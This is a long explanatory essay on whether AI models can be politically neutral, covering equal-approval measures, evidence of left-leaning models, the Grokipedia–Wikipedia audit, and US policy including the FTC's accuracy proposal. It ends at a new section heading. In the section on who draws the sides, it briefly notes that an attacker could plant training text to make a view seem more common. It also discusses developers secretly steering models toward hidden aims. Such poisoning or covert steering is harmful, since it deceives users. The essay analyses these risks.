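### When one side approves of a falsehood

Suppose a town is debating a new phone mast, and many opponents wrongly believe that masts spread viruses. An answer that corrects this belief scores 0.78 with supporters and 0.45 with opponents. An answer that avoids the subject scores 0.68 and 0.66. The second answer is the neutral one under maximum equal approval, though it leaves out something readers need to know.

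Stray and colleagues reply that each side would object to the other's false claims. If an answer claimed that masts spread viruses, supporters of the masts would disapprove, and their disapproval would count against it. They expect this to make models more accurate. They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. They argue that suppressing a widely held belief is dangerous because factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy, though they allow exceptions, such as incitement to violence. In the 2025 article, Stray adds that a model need not hedge about the shape of the earth by default, but should present the best case for a flat earth to a user who believes in one, alongside the better arguments for a round one.

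The reply works better against false statements than against omissions, because supporters of the mast may not mind if an answer says nothing about viruses. PARETO can't settle this because it covered only disputes about values. An earlier research proposal, Stray's *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), included questions with clear factual answers and a test of whether people who changed their minds moved towards the better-supported view, but neither part has been carried out yet.

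### Small groups with much at stake

Equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. Suppose 900 people are on one side and 100 on the other, and an answer's scores are the shares of each side that approve of it. An answer that scores 0.80 and 0.20 pleases 740 people, and one that scores 0.55 and 0.55 pleases 550. If both are on the frontier, the second is the neutral answer. Stray and colleagues cite this equal weighting as their first reply to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's criticism that formal equality between unequal groups preserves the status quo. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away from a shared source of information. They accept that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight, but leave this for later work.

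Their first reply helps a minority only if that minority forms a side of its own. In the debate over whether trans athletes must compete according to their sex at birth, trans people are a small part of the side that mostly opposes the rule. The score for that side is an average, so an answer could score well by satisfying its other members even if nearly every trans reader found it insulting. Developers could report approval separately for the people a policy affects most, but they would then have to decide who those people are.

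### Who draws the sides

PARETO offered two positions on whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights", while Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on the same question. Someone who wanted both some regulation and strong gun rights had to join a side in PARETO, and the balanced answer had no paragraph for that position. Whoever words the question used to divide people into sides therefore influences which answer counts as neutral.

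Stray and colleagues would eventually replace their hand-picked sides with clusters of real opinion, following their rule that views should be included according to how many people hold them. Developers would still have to choose the population and the number of groups, which Stray thinks could be as low as three to five in practice. Slachmuijlder (2025), a peacebuilding specialist, warns in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* that bad actors could manipulate the measure. Stray also acknowledges this risk. An attacker could plant text in a model's training data to make a view seem more common than it is.

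A side can also gain by being hard to please. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.50 with one side and 0.70 with the other because the first side dislikes hearing its opponents' views. A version tilted towards the first side scores 0.58 and 0.60. The tilted version counts as more neutral because its gap is smaller, so the less tolerant side gets an answer that favours it. This didn't happen much on average in PARETO, but conservatives' reaction to balanced answers on abortion shows that it could on particular issues. Stray's original question, whether an answer fairly includes one's view among others, reduces the problem because people can say yes without liking the rest of the answer.

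### Answers that please without informing

People can approve of an answer that teaches them nothing. Stray and colleagues expect readers to reject weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other side, so that only strong, fair arguments remain. Participants' written comments give mixed support for this expectation. The table shows how often people who liked an answer mentioned certain reasons.

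| Reason for liking the answer | Default answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced presentation | 29% | 66% |
| Clear and concise | 82% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy | 24% | 13% |
| Supporting evidence | 10% | 3% |

Readers of the balanced answers evidently valued fairness more than content. This doesn't show that the answers were less accurate, because a model classified the comments and people mention whatever stands out most. The 150-word limit also left little room for evidence. But participants judged the answers only by impression, and nobody checked what they had learned. The person who asked about the Spanish-speaking neighbour needed to know what the law says, and two equally popular paragraphs on deportation could fail to tell them.

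## Whether an accurate model can be politically neutral

A model's answers can be graded as correct or incorrect in factual disputes, but not in disputes about values like those in PARETO. Suppose two parties disagree about ten factual questions, and the evidence supports the first party on seven and the second on three. A model that answers all ten correctly will agree with the first party more often, so its answers will help that party more, even though nobody designed it to help either one.

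Factual disputes in the United States do seem to divide unevenly between the parties. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to misleading posts. A correction counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Of the 19,569 corrections that passed this test between January 2023 and June 2024, 70 per cent concerned posts by Republicans and 30 per cent posts by Democrats. The number of posts from each party doesn't explain the gap, since Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of posts. But volunteers choose which posts to correct, so these figures don't measure how often each party is wrong.

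AI fact-checkers show a similar pattern. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts. But the two were far from reliable, since on 13.6 per cent of the posts that both checked, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false.

The imbalance may have more to do with the supply of false stories than with conservatism itself. Ohio State University's *conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) describes a study in which both liberals and conservatives made errors that favoured their own side, but more of the circulating misinformation supported conservative positions. An accurate model might agree more often with the right in another country or decade.

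### Hagendorff's argument for an inevitable left lean

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a well-trained model has to lean left and that researchers are wrong to treat this as a defect. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. A harmless model avoids hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of liberals. Developers do not tell their models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.
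3. An honest model follows the best evidence and expert consensus. People on the far right reject that consensus more often, for example on climate change and vaccines.
4. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and removing the lean would make it more harmful or less truthful.

The step about honesty is sound for Hagendorff's examples, since an honest model cannot deny climate change to please anyone. But his examples cover only a few disputes, and the evidence does not always favour the left.

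In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected published economic findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, interventionists might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while free marketeers might expect it to reduce hiring. Of the 878 findings that matched one side's expectation, 57.7 per cent matched the interventionists' and 42.3 per cent matched the free marketeers'. A model that reported these findings honestly would therefore contradict the interventionists in more than four cases out of ten.

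Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the findings. On average, the models were right 70.3 per cent of the time when the result favoured intervention and 59.8 per cent when it favoured the market. Lee and colleagues interpret this gap as ideological bias, but sensible guessing could explain much of it. A guesser with no ideology who knew only the overall split, and predicted the interventionist result 57.7 per cent of the time, would be right on 57.7 per cent of the interventionist findings and 42.3 per cent of the others, a gap of about 15 points.

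The direction of the models' errors is better evidence. The guesser would make about 214 errors in each direction. Among closed-source models, errors towards intervention outnumbered errors towards the market by only 2.3 for every 100 errors, and among open-source models by 7.3. Some of the open-source models' lean therefore seems to be error, which a developer who values honesty should want to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured the market.

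### Whose harm counts

Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness draws on moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. According to this theory, liberals focus on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. If the theory is right, a developer who trains a model only for care and fairness leaves out part of conservative morality.

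Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues reject moral foundations theory in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*. They argue that everyone condemns what seems harmful, but that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially vulnerable. For example, liberals are more likely to call for protecting Black Americans, and conservatives for protecting police officers. The researchers also point out that answers about loyalty and authority correlated at 0.88 in the theory's early data, which is high for supposedly separate foundations. Their participants all lived in the United States, and most of their samples did not represent the whole country.

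Hagendorff's conclusion does not follow on either account. If Haidt is right, the lean comes from a decision to leave out some values. If Womick and colleagues are right, it comes from a decision about which victims to consider, since a model could be trained to avoid harm to a fetus or to a believer whose faith people mock. Developers make both decisions, and they could make them differently.

Hagendorff also cites research in which liberals tend to reason more reflectively, and left-led governments tend to spend less on the military and reduce inequality. These findings are averages, and the comparison of governments depends on which outcomes are counted. Someone who also counted crime or lost jobs as harms might rank the governments differently. A party with a good average record can still be wrong about the question a user has asked.

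The claim that an aligned model must lean left also has counterexamples. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on twelve measures of political ideology. ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable lean, despite the paper's title. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in nearly all its answers to the Washington Post's questions. Google did not have to give up harmlessness or honesty to get these results.

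The type of question can also change which way a model leans. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) describes models that leaned left on abstract questions from a Swiss voting advice service but were centrist or centre-right on actual referendums. One explanation it offers is that models reject more proposals of every kind once the trade-offs are explicit. Left-wing parties support more proposals for change, so rejecting more proposals moves the models away from those parties.

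Hagendorff replies that genuine neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm. Like Iwasa's argument, this counts against neutrality about everything, but not against neutrality in a single dispute.

### Whether training for truth moves models left

Hagendorff's main experimental support comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies reward models, which score answers during preference training and so can pass their biases on to a language model. The researchers trained base models of three sizes separately on each of four sets of true and false statements. The sets covered science, facts about people and things from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and obvious facts written by other models. Before training, the researchers removed the few examples with explicit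 political content.

They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions. On taxes, right-leaning statements scored higher, and on the death penalty the lean was weak or reversed.

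Hagendorff thinks this happened because truthful models accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health. That cannot explain the result for labour unions, a subject on which people disagree largely about values. Fulay and colleagues also considered another explanation, that false statements and right-leaning statements share habits of wording, such as more frequent negation. A simple model that learned only short word sequences supported this idea somewhat for just one of the four sets. The researchers reached no conclusion about the cause. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its reward models were small even for 2024 and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements.

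Later work supports the finding about size more than the finding about truth. In *Large Means Left* (2025), every model agreed more with left-leaning German parties than with right-leaning ones, and larger models did so more strongly. But large models differ from small ones in many ways besides accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' economics test, closed-source models were more accurate than open-source models on contested findings (60.8 per cent correct against 51.7 per cent), yet their errors leaned less towards intervention.

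### Raters, training text and company choices

The opposing view is that the lean comes from the people and texts that shape a model, so developers can remove it. Neuman and colleagues list four likely causes:

- The training text comes disproportionately from urban, educated, Western writers.
- Human raters follow company guidelines that reward inclusive language.
- Academic ethics concentrates on care and fairness.
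- Companies prefer answers that are unlikely to provoke a backlash.

These are plausible, but the evidence for them includes the models' explanations of their own answers, which Neuman and colleagues acknowledge are unreliable. They also don't regard the lean as an error. They distinguish bias, meaning distorted or closed-minded judgement, from a legitimate difference in moral emphasis.

The evidence on training text is stronger. Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples of documents from the training data of three open-source model families. The pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The post-training data of one model, OLMo 3, leaned further left, with ratios of 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning examples and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models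 averaged 0.88, and it was already strong in most base models. This does not prove that the data caused the lean, and counting documents cannot show which of them are accurate.

Other comparisons suggest that post-training plays a larger role. Neuman and colleagues found that fine-tuned models generally leaned further left than their base versions, and *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies reached the same conclusion. Base models follow instructions poorly and often give inconsistent answers, so a weak lean is easy to miss in them. Most likely, pretraining produces a mild lean and post-training usually strengthens it.

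Hagendorff thinks that models acquire the lean in post-training. This partly supports his opponents' case, because if a developer's choices at that stage add a lean, other choices could reduce it. He could answer that models acquire the lean then because that is when developers teach harmlessness and honesty. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model with the same standard of accuracy but different raters and different rules about harm. If the lean changed and the accuracy did not, the lean would not be a consequence of honesty.

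A crude attempt to correct a model's political lean could still make the model less accurate. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* cites work in which training on partisan text shifted a model's ideology and made it worse at detecting misinformation. A developer who wants to reduce a political lean should therefore check that the model's factual answers have not got worse.

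### False balance and reliable sources

A developer can make a model look neutral by having it give both sides of every dispute equal space. On a factual question, this can produce false balance, presenting two claims as equally well supported when they are not. A parent who reads one paragraph saying that vaccines do not cause autism, and another of the same length saying that they do, may conclude that doctors are evenly divided.

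Wikipedia's answer is its neutral point of view policy, under which editors should give each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. They should also describe significant views fairly, separate facts from opinions, and avoid exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts. An article on vaccines can mention the claim that they cause autism, but it should make clear that the evidence is against it.

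Although Stray modelled maximum equal approval on Wikipedia's policy, he and his colleagues choose which views to include by how many people hold them rather than how many sources support them. Suppose a quarter of the public believes a claim that no reliable source supports. The claim would get a place in an answer with room for four positions under their rule, but little or no space under Wikipedia's.

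Wikipedia's policy shifts much of the argument to the choice of sources. Elon Musk has complained that Wikipedia treats "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source and so becomes an extension of it. In October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger (2025), a co-founder and now a critic of Wikipedia, welcomes the new encyclopedia's wider range of sources, which he thinks gives articles richer and more relevant detail. But he gave the first version only a "C".

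Admitting more sources doesn't remove the need to judge them. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes how Grokipedia wrongly linked her to Twitter's moderation of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop. She reported the errors to a chatbot, which took about two weeks to fix them. On Wikipedia, she could have presented evidence to human editors and appealed their decision.

Nobody can check a source without relying on other sources, which may also be disputed, but some ways of checking are better than others. A developer could publish the standards its model uses to rank sources, apply them equally to left-wing and right-wing outlets, and let people challenge the results. It could also check which outlets correct their mistakes and whose reports match court records or official data. These steps would not satisfy everyone, but critics could dispute specific standards and findings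 rather than the company's good faith.

### The audit of Grokipedia and Wikipedia

According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), 56 per cent of the Grokipedia articles in its sample derived from Wikipedia, and these were on average 90 per cent similar to the originals.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) compares 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. Four grader models rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then used political scientists' ratings of the politicians' parties to see which ideologies each encyclopedia favoured. All four graders, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's.

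| Grader model | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians from parties on the economic right. Being one standard deviation further right was associated with a rating 0.22 points higher, the largest effect of any ideology in the study. Support for LGBT equality was associated with a rating 0.10 points lower in Grokipedia and 0.08 points higher in Wikipedia. Wikipedia showed no significant slant on economic policy. Both encyclopedias were slanted, but Grokipedia's slant was larger and covered more issues.

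The graders differed greatly in strictness, and nobody compared their ratings with human judgements. The definition of neutrality they were given was inspired by Wikipedia's policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for 100 pairs, 86 per cent of the ratings did not change. The definition is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the models may have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training.

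The audit also measured how the articles portrayed politicians, not whether the facts were right. An article that correctly reports a minister's conviction for fraud might look hostile, and a friendly one might leave the conviction out. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, criticises Grokipedia's errors but finds that AI is good at turning up details from obscure parts of the internet.

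### A question of fact and a question of value

Suppose a user asks whether human activity is the main cause of global warming since 1950. The evidence shows that it is, so an accurate model should answer yes, whichever party the user supports. It can add what remains uncertain, such as exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. It can also explain, without mockery, why some people doubt the consensus, but it should not give their view equal space in the answer.

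Now suppose the user asks whether the country should tax carbon emissions. The answer again depends partly on facts, such as how far the tax would cut emissions and who would pay. Imagine everyone agrees that the tax would cost each household $200 today and spare it $300 of damage in fifty years. A person who gives future losses the same weight as present ones will support the tax. Someone who discounts future losses by 2 per cent a year will oppose it, because $300 in fifty years then counts for only 300/1.02⁵⁰, or about $111.

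A model could correct either person's figures, but better figures would not settle how much weight the future deserves. The model could show them that their disagreement comes from the discount rate and give the best reasons for each choice of rate. If it instead told them that climate science requires the tax, it would be presenting a value judgement as a scientific finding, even if every fact it cited was correct.

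## How the United States government defines unbiased AI

Since 2025 the US government has defined an unbiased model as one that is both accurate and neutral. President Donald Trump's administration treats ideology as something developers add to a model at the expense of truth. Civil rights groups and many state attorneys general reply that models pick up bias from their data without anyone adding it, and that removing it makes them more accurate. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the same change distorts a model or corrects it.

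### The order on "woke AI"

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
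- Ideological neutrality: a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

The order gives examples of what it opposes. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images of people of other races. The first model was inaccurate and the second treated similar requests differently, so both would also be at fault under most definitions of fairness that researchers use.

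The order's definition of DEI covers much more than this. It includes distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation" of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Intersectionality is harder to classify as a distortion than a picture of a Viking that contradicts the historical record, because part of it is a claim about how to detect discrimination that the résumé experiments support. An agency that wants to avoid discrimination by race or sex, as the order also demands, would have good reason to compare Black men with white men and Black women. The order leaves open whether a developer who runs such a test has "incorporated" intersectionality. A model that explains the concept because a user asked about it should still comply.

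In Patten's terms, the rule for developers is close to neutrality of aim, because it forbids only judgements that developers encode on purpose. A developer who accidentally gives a model even a strong political lean, by choosing a dataset carelessly, does not break the rule. The examples are also one-sided. Conservatives criticise every concept on the list, although a model that promoted nationalism would also violate the general principle.

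The order also lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, where practicable. This resembles the system transparency that Fisher and colleagues describe, in which a slant remains but the developer tells people about it. On this reading, a vendor could sell the government an openly progressive or openly conservative model. But the same principle also requires models to be neutral tools and mentions no exception, so it is uncertain whether disclosure alone would satisfy an agency.

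### From the order to contract terms

The White House budget office turned these principles into purchasing rules. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), its director, Russell Vought, told agencies to include the principles in every new purchase order for a language model. His version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed than the original, although the executive order still contains them.

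Agencies must ask each vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They can ask for more where the planned use calls for it, including:

- the system prompt and the kinds of output that filters block;
- the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts;
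- any training that took place outside the United States;
- any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government.

The last item would cover changes a developer made because of a state law against discrimination. An agency may ask about these changes, but the memo does not require it to reject a model with them.

Vought's memo sets no minimum score for neutrality or accuracy. If one vendor reports 98 per cent on a test of even-handedness and another reports 85 per cent, each agency has to decide what the difference means. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to revise those contracts only where practicable, but before extending them at the latest.

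The penalties are more definite. Vought tells agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays to remove the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its new solicitations and orders. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. His memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

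### The FTC's proposal

Trump's procurement order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI works in the private marketplace. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, proposed applying a similar standard to that marketplace. Trump had told it to do so in a second order, signed in December 2025, which asked for a statement on when the ban overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". Moriarty (2026) notes that the FTC had 90 days to publish the statement, but it took more than six months. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote.

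The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the proposal in detail. The reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give users the best answer that the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards other aims misleads those consumers. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question.
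4. The company can avoid deception by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.
5. A company that steers its system to comply with a state law still deceives consumers if it does not tell them. If a state law requires deception, federal law overrides it.

The proposal does not treat every wrong or incomplete answer as deception. According to Spencer Fane (2026), it does not count blocking illegal content, preventing cyberattacks, or errors caused by real technical limits. In a passage quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the FTC accepts that users also want short, clear answers and may ask for something deliberately inaccurate as entertainment.

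Most of the FTC's earlier work on AI concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, according to Inside Privacy (2026). In those cases, the FTC could compare an advertisement with the product. In a case about bias, it would have to find an implied promise of neutrality and show that the developer broke it by pursuing a hidden aim.

Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the text remains a proposal unless the commissioners vote to adopt it. The law firm BCLP points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency gives, so even a final version would have limited force. But a company that ignored it would risk an investigation.

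### What Colorado's law required

The FTC's main example of a state law that could lead to deception comes from Colorado. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the state's original 2024 law with its May 2026 replacement. Both laws concern "consequential decisions", such as whom to hire or lend to.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
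| Discrimination | New duty on developers and users of AI systems to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" | Existing state law on discrimination applies |
| Risk policy and impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Notice to people before the system is used on them | Required | Required |
| Enforcement | State attorney general only | State attorney general only |
| Start date | 30 June 2026, after a delay from February | 1 January 2027 |

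The 2024 law never took effect. Industry critics had opposed it from the start, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it by Elon Musk's company xAI. A stay then stopped enforcement, but only because the legislature was likely to replace the law, so the case did not settle whether it was constitutional. Under the replacement, a person who receives an unfavorable automated decision can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each.

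The FTC argues that the replacement law raises many of the same concerns, because the threat of liability puts "pressure" on developers to alter what their models produce. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further, arguing that such laws would force companies to train models in a particular way, add caveats or withhold answers. That overstates what the law requires. It applies existing discrimination law to automated decisions, divides fault between developer and user according to their responsibility, and protects a developer whose customer uses the system in an unintended way. Liability can still make developers cautious, but it has the same effect on managers who make hiring decisions.

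A 2026 Connecticut law encourages testing AI systems for bias and correcting it, which the FTC regards with suspicion. Under the law, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated system made the decision, but courts may treat earlier testing for bias as a mitigating factor. A developer that tests a hiring model for racial gaps and corrects them is therefore in a better position in Connecticut, but the FTC's proposal would have the developer consider whether its customers knew about the correction.

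### The case for the proposal

The government's case depends on the fact that users cannot inspect how a model was trained. Someone who asks a model about the history of slavery or the risks of a drug cannot correct for a slant they don't know about. A disclosure rule leaves developers free to build whatever model they like. It also protects people who disagree with the developer's aims, whether those aims are progressive or conservative.

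The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, supports the proposal but wants it to cover more. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks the FTC to make companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial foreign government. Such outlets publish a great deal and charge nothing, so models can easily find them. FDD compares this to existing rules that require people who endorse products to disclose hidden connections to the seller. The request doesn't fit the FTC's theory very well, because the theory concerns aims that a developer chooses, and a model can favour Russian state media without its developer having chosen that. But an accidental slant can be just as harmful to a reader who wants accurate information.

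Others support parts of it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues aims they would not expect, but argues that parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established method of analysis. The trade group ACT wants the FTC to judge consumers' expectations based on the product and how it is used. People who buy a Bible study app, for example, may have different expectations than people who use a general assistant.

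### Free speech and the state as judge of truth

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's decisions about what a model should and should not write, because they are editorial choices. It relies on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not interfere with private speech to produce a better balance of views. Requiring disclosure would not necessarily solve the problem, because courts have repeatedly rejected rules that make companies state their policies on controversial subjects.

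Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. A federal agency would announce that newspapers promise to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few people would accept this as ordinary consumer protection.

The FTC would probably answer that it targets misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer is strong if a company advertises a model as free of political bias while instructing it to favour one party. The ACLU itself wants the FTC to keep acting against false advertising. The answer is weaker if the only evidence of a promise is that a company called its model "helpful". Much of the legal dispute is therefore about how much a general promise of quality implies about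 political neutrality.

The three groups also warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The concern is realistic because the government's view of AI bias has already reversed once. According to Brookings, President Joe Biden's order on AI emphasised the danger that AI would worsen discrimination, whereas Trump blamed the focus on equity for holding AI back. The groups add that the FTC does not propose a neutral standard, because it describes "so-called 'equity'" as an aim that suppresses accuracy, which marks one side of a political debate as suspect. They accept that the procurement order may be lawful, because the government can generally choose what speech to buy.

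Their technical objection is that developers have no unaltered, truthful model to return to, because post-training always requires them to decide what a good answer looks like. They conclude that accuracy is a clear standard for a program that diagnoses a disease, a vaguer one for a program that assesses job applicants, and an incoherent one for a language model's behaviour as a whole. This is a good reply to the claim that ideology enters only when a developer interferes, but it does not show that the FTC could never identify a false answer. As the groups acknowledge, individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. A narrow rule against secretly training a model to give false answers to factual questions would avoid this objection, though not necessarily the free speech objection.

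### What consumers expect

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) objects that the FTC cites no case in which a company's efforts to obey a civil rights law or a state AI law deceived anyone. It also questions the premise that consumers trust AI, citing surveys that find widespread distrust. But a person can doubt a model's answers and still assume that nobody slanted them on purpose.

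The ACLU cites a survey in which 91 per cent of British adults thought that AI systems should treat people fairly. This shows what people in Britain want from AI systems, not what Americans expect from them. To test the FTC's premise, researchers would have to ask Americans what they assume a hiring or lending system does about discrimination, and whether learning what it actually does would change how they used it.

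The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, including Colorado's, argues that people expect the products they buy to comply with the law. Developers already stop their models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, and nobody calls those models deceptive. The FTC exempts blocking illegal content for a similar reason. The agency would therefore have to explain why consumers expect a model to comply with criminal law but are surprised when it complies with a law against discrimination.

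The attorneys general also argue that the FTC cannot override a state law through a policy statement, because that power belongs to Congress and the courts. The proposal's disclosure option makes a conflict between the laws less likely, since a company could comply with both by obeying Colorado's law and telling its customers that it has done so. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the whole proposal, which it considers an attempt to claim powers Congress never granted.

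### Bias testing as a way to accuracy

Civil rights groups also reject the assumption that making AI fairer makes it less accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn program that recommended men for jobs more often than women because men searched for work more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for this would help employers find good candidates. The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a system that accepts white tenants and rejects Black tenants in similar circumstances. Correcting the system would help a landlord find reliable tenants, so it would be strange to call the correction deceptive.

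These examples don't prove the attorneys general's claim that none of the changes companies make to comply with the law reduces accuracy. Chouldechova showed that fairness and accuracy can conflict when groups actually differ in the outcome a program predicts. Bias testing often makes a model more accurate, but it can also reveal a gap that an accurate model would reproduce.

### One change to a lending model

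Suppose a developer sells banks a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. One bank lends to everyone above a certain score, and 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants qualify. The developer discovers that the model gives lower scores to people who move house often, which Black applicants in the area do more than white applicants. After the developer retrains the model without that information, 50 per cent of Black applicants qualify, and still 60 per cent of white applicants.

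A civil rights lawyer could see this change as a duty. Some laws forbid disparate impact, so a rule that never mentions race can still be unlawful if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Colorado's 2024 law would have required both the developer and the bank to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student loan company over AI screening that the office describes as discriminatory.

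Under the FTC's theory, the same change could be a distortion, because the bank wanted the best available prediction of repayment and the developer also tried to reduce the racial gap without saying so. Arnold & Porter lists lending among the areas where a developer might alter outputs to reduce the risk of a claim.

The developer can test whether the change makes the model less accurate. Suppose the old version correctly predicts the outcome of 9,000 out of 10,000 past loans. If the new version gets 9,010 right, moving house was a misleading signal, and the bank has lost no accuracy. If it gets 8,900 right, the bank has given up 100 correct predictions to halve the gap. This test can still mislead because, as the IAPP points out about the proposal in general, accuracy can mean matching the data or matching the world, and the data may misrepresent the world. For instance, if the bank used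 to charge Black borrowers higher interest, some of them may have defaulted because of the rate and not because they were unreliable.

In the second case, the developer could tell the bank exactly what it removed, how far the gap fell and how many fewer predictions were correct as a result. The bank would then have little basis for claiming it was deceived, and the developer would still have reduced the gap. A vaguer notice might not be enough, since Arnold & Porter considers it unclear whether the FTC would accept a general statement that a system's outputs comply with anti-discrimination laws.

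The loan applicant is a consumer too, as well as the bank. The ACLU points out that the FTC has long interpreted "consumer" to include people on whom a company uses a product, such as workers whom an AI tool evaluates. A Black applicant who moves often but always pays her debts may expect the bank to judge her on her payments, while the bank may expect the model to use every fact that improves its predictions. A standard that protects consumers' expectations does not determine which of these should prevail.

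## Whether models value lives equally

A basic test of fairness is whether a model gives everyone's life the same weight. A model that advises a hospital or an aid agency could fail this test without stating that some lives matter more, so researchers try to infer the weights from its choices. They express the result as an exchange rate, which is the number of lives of one kind that the model appears to value as much as one life of another kind.

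### From forced choices to exchange rates

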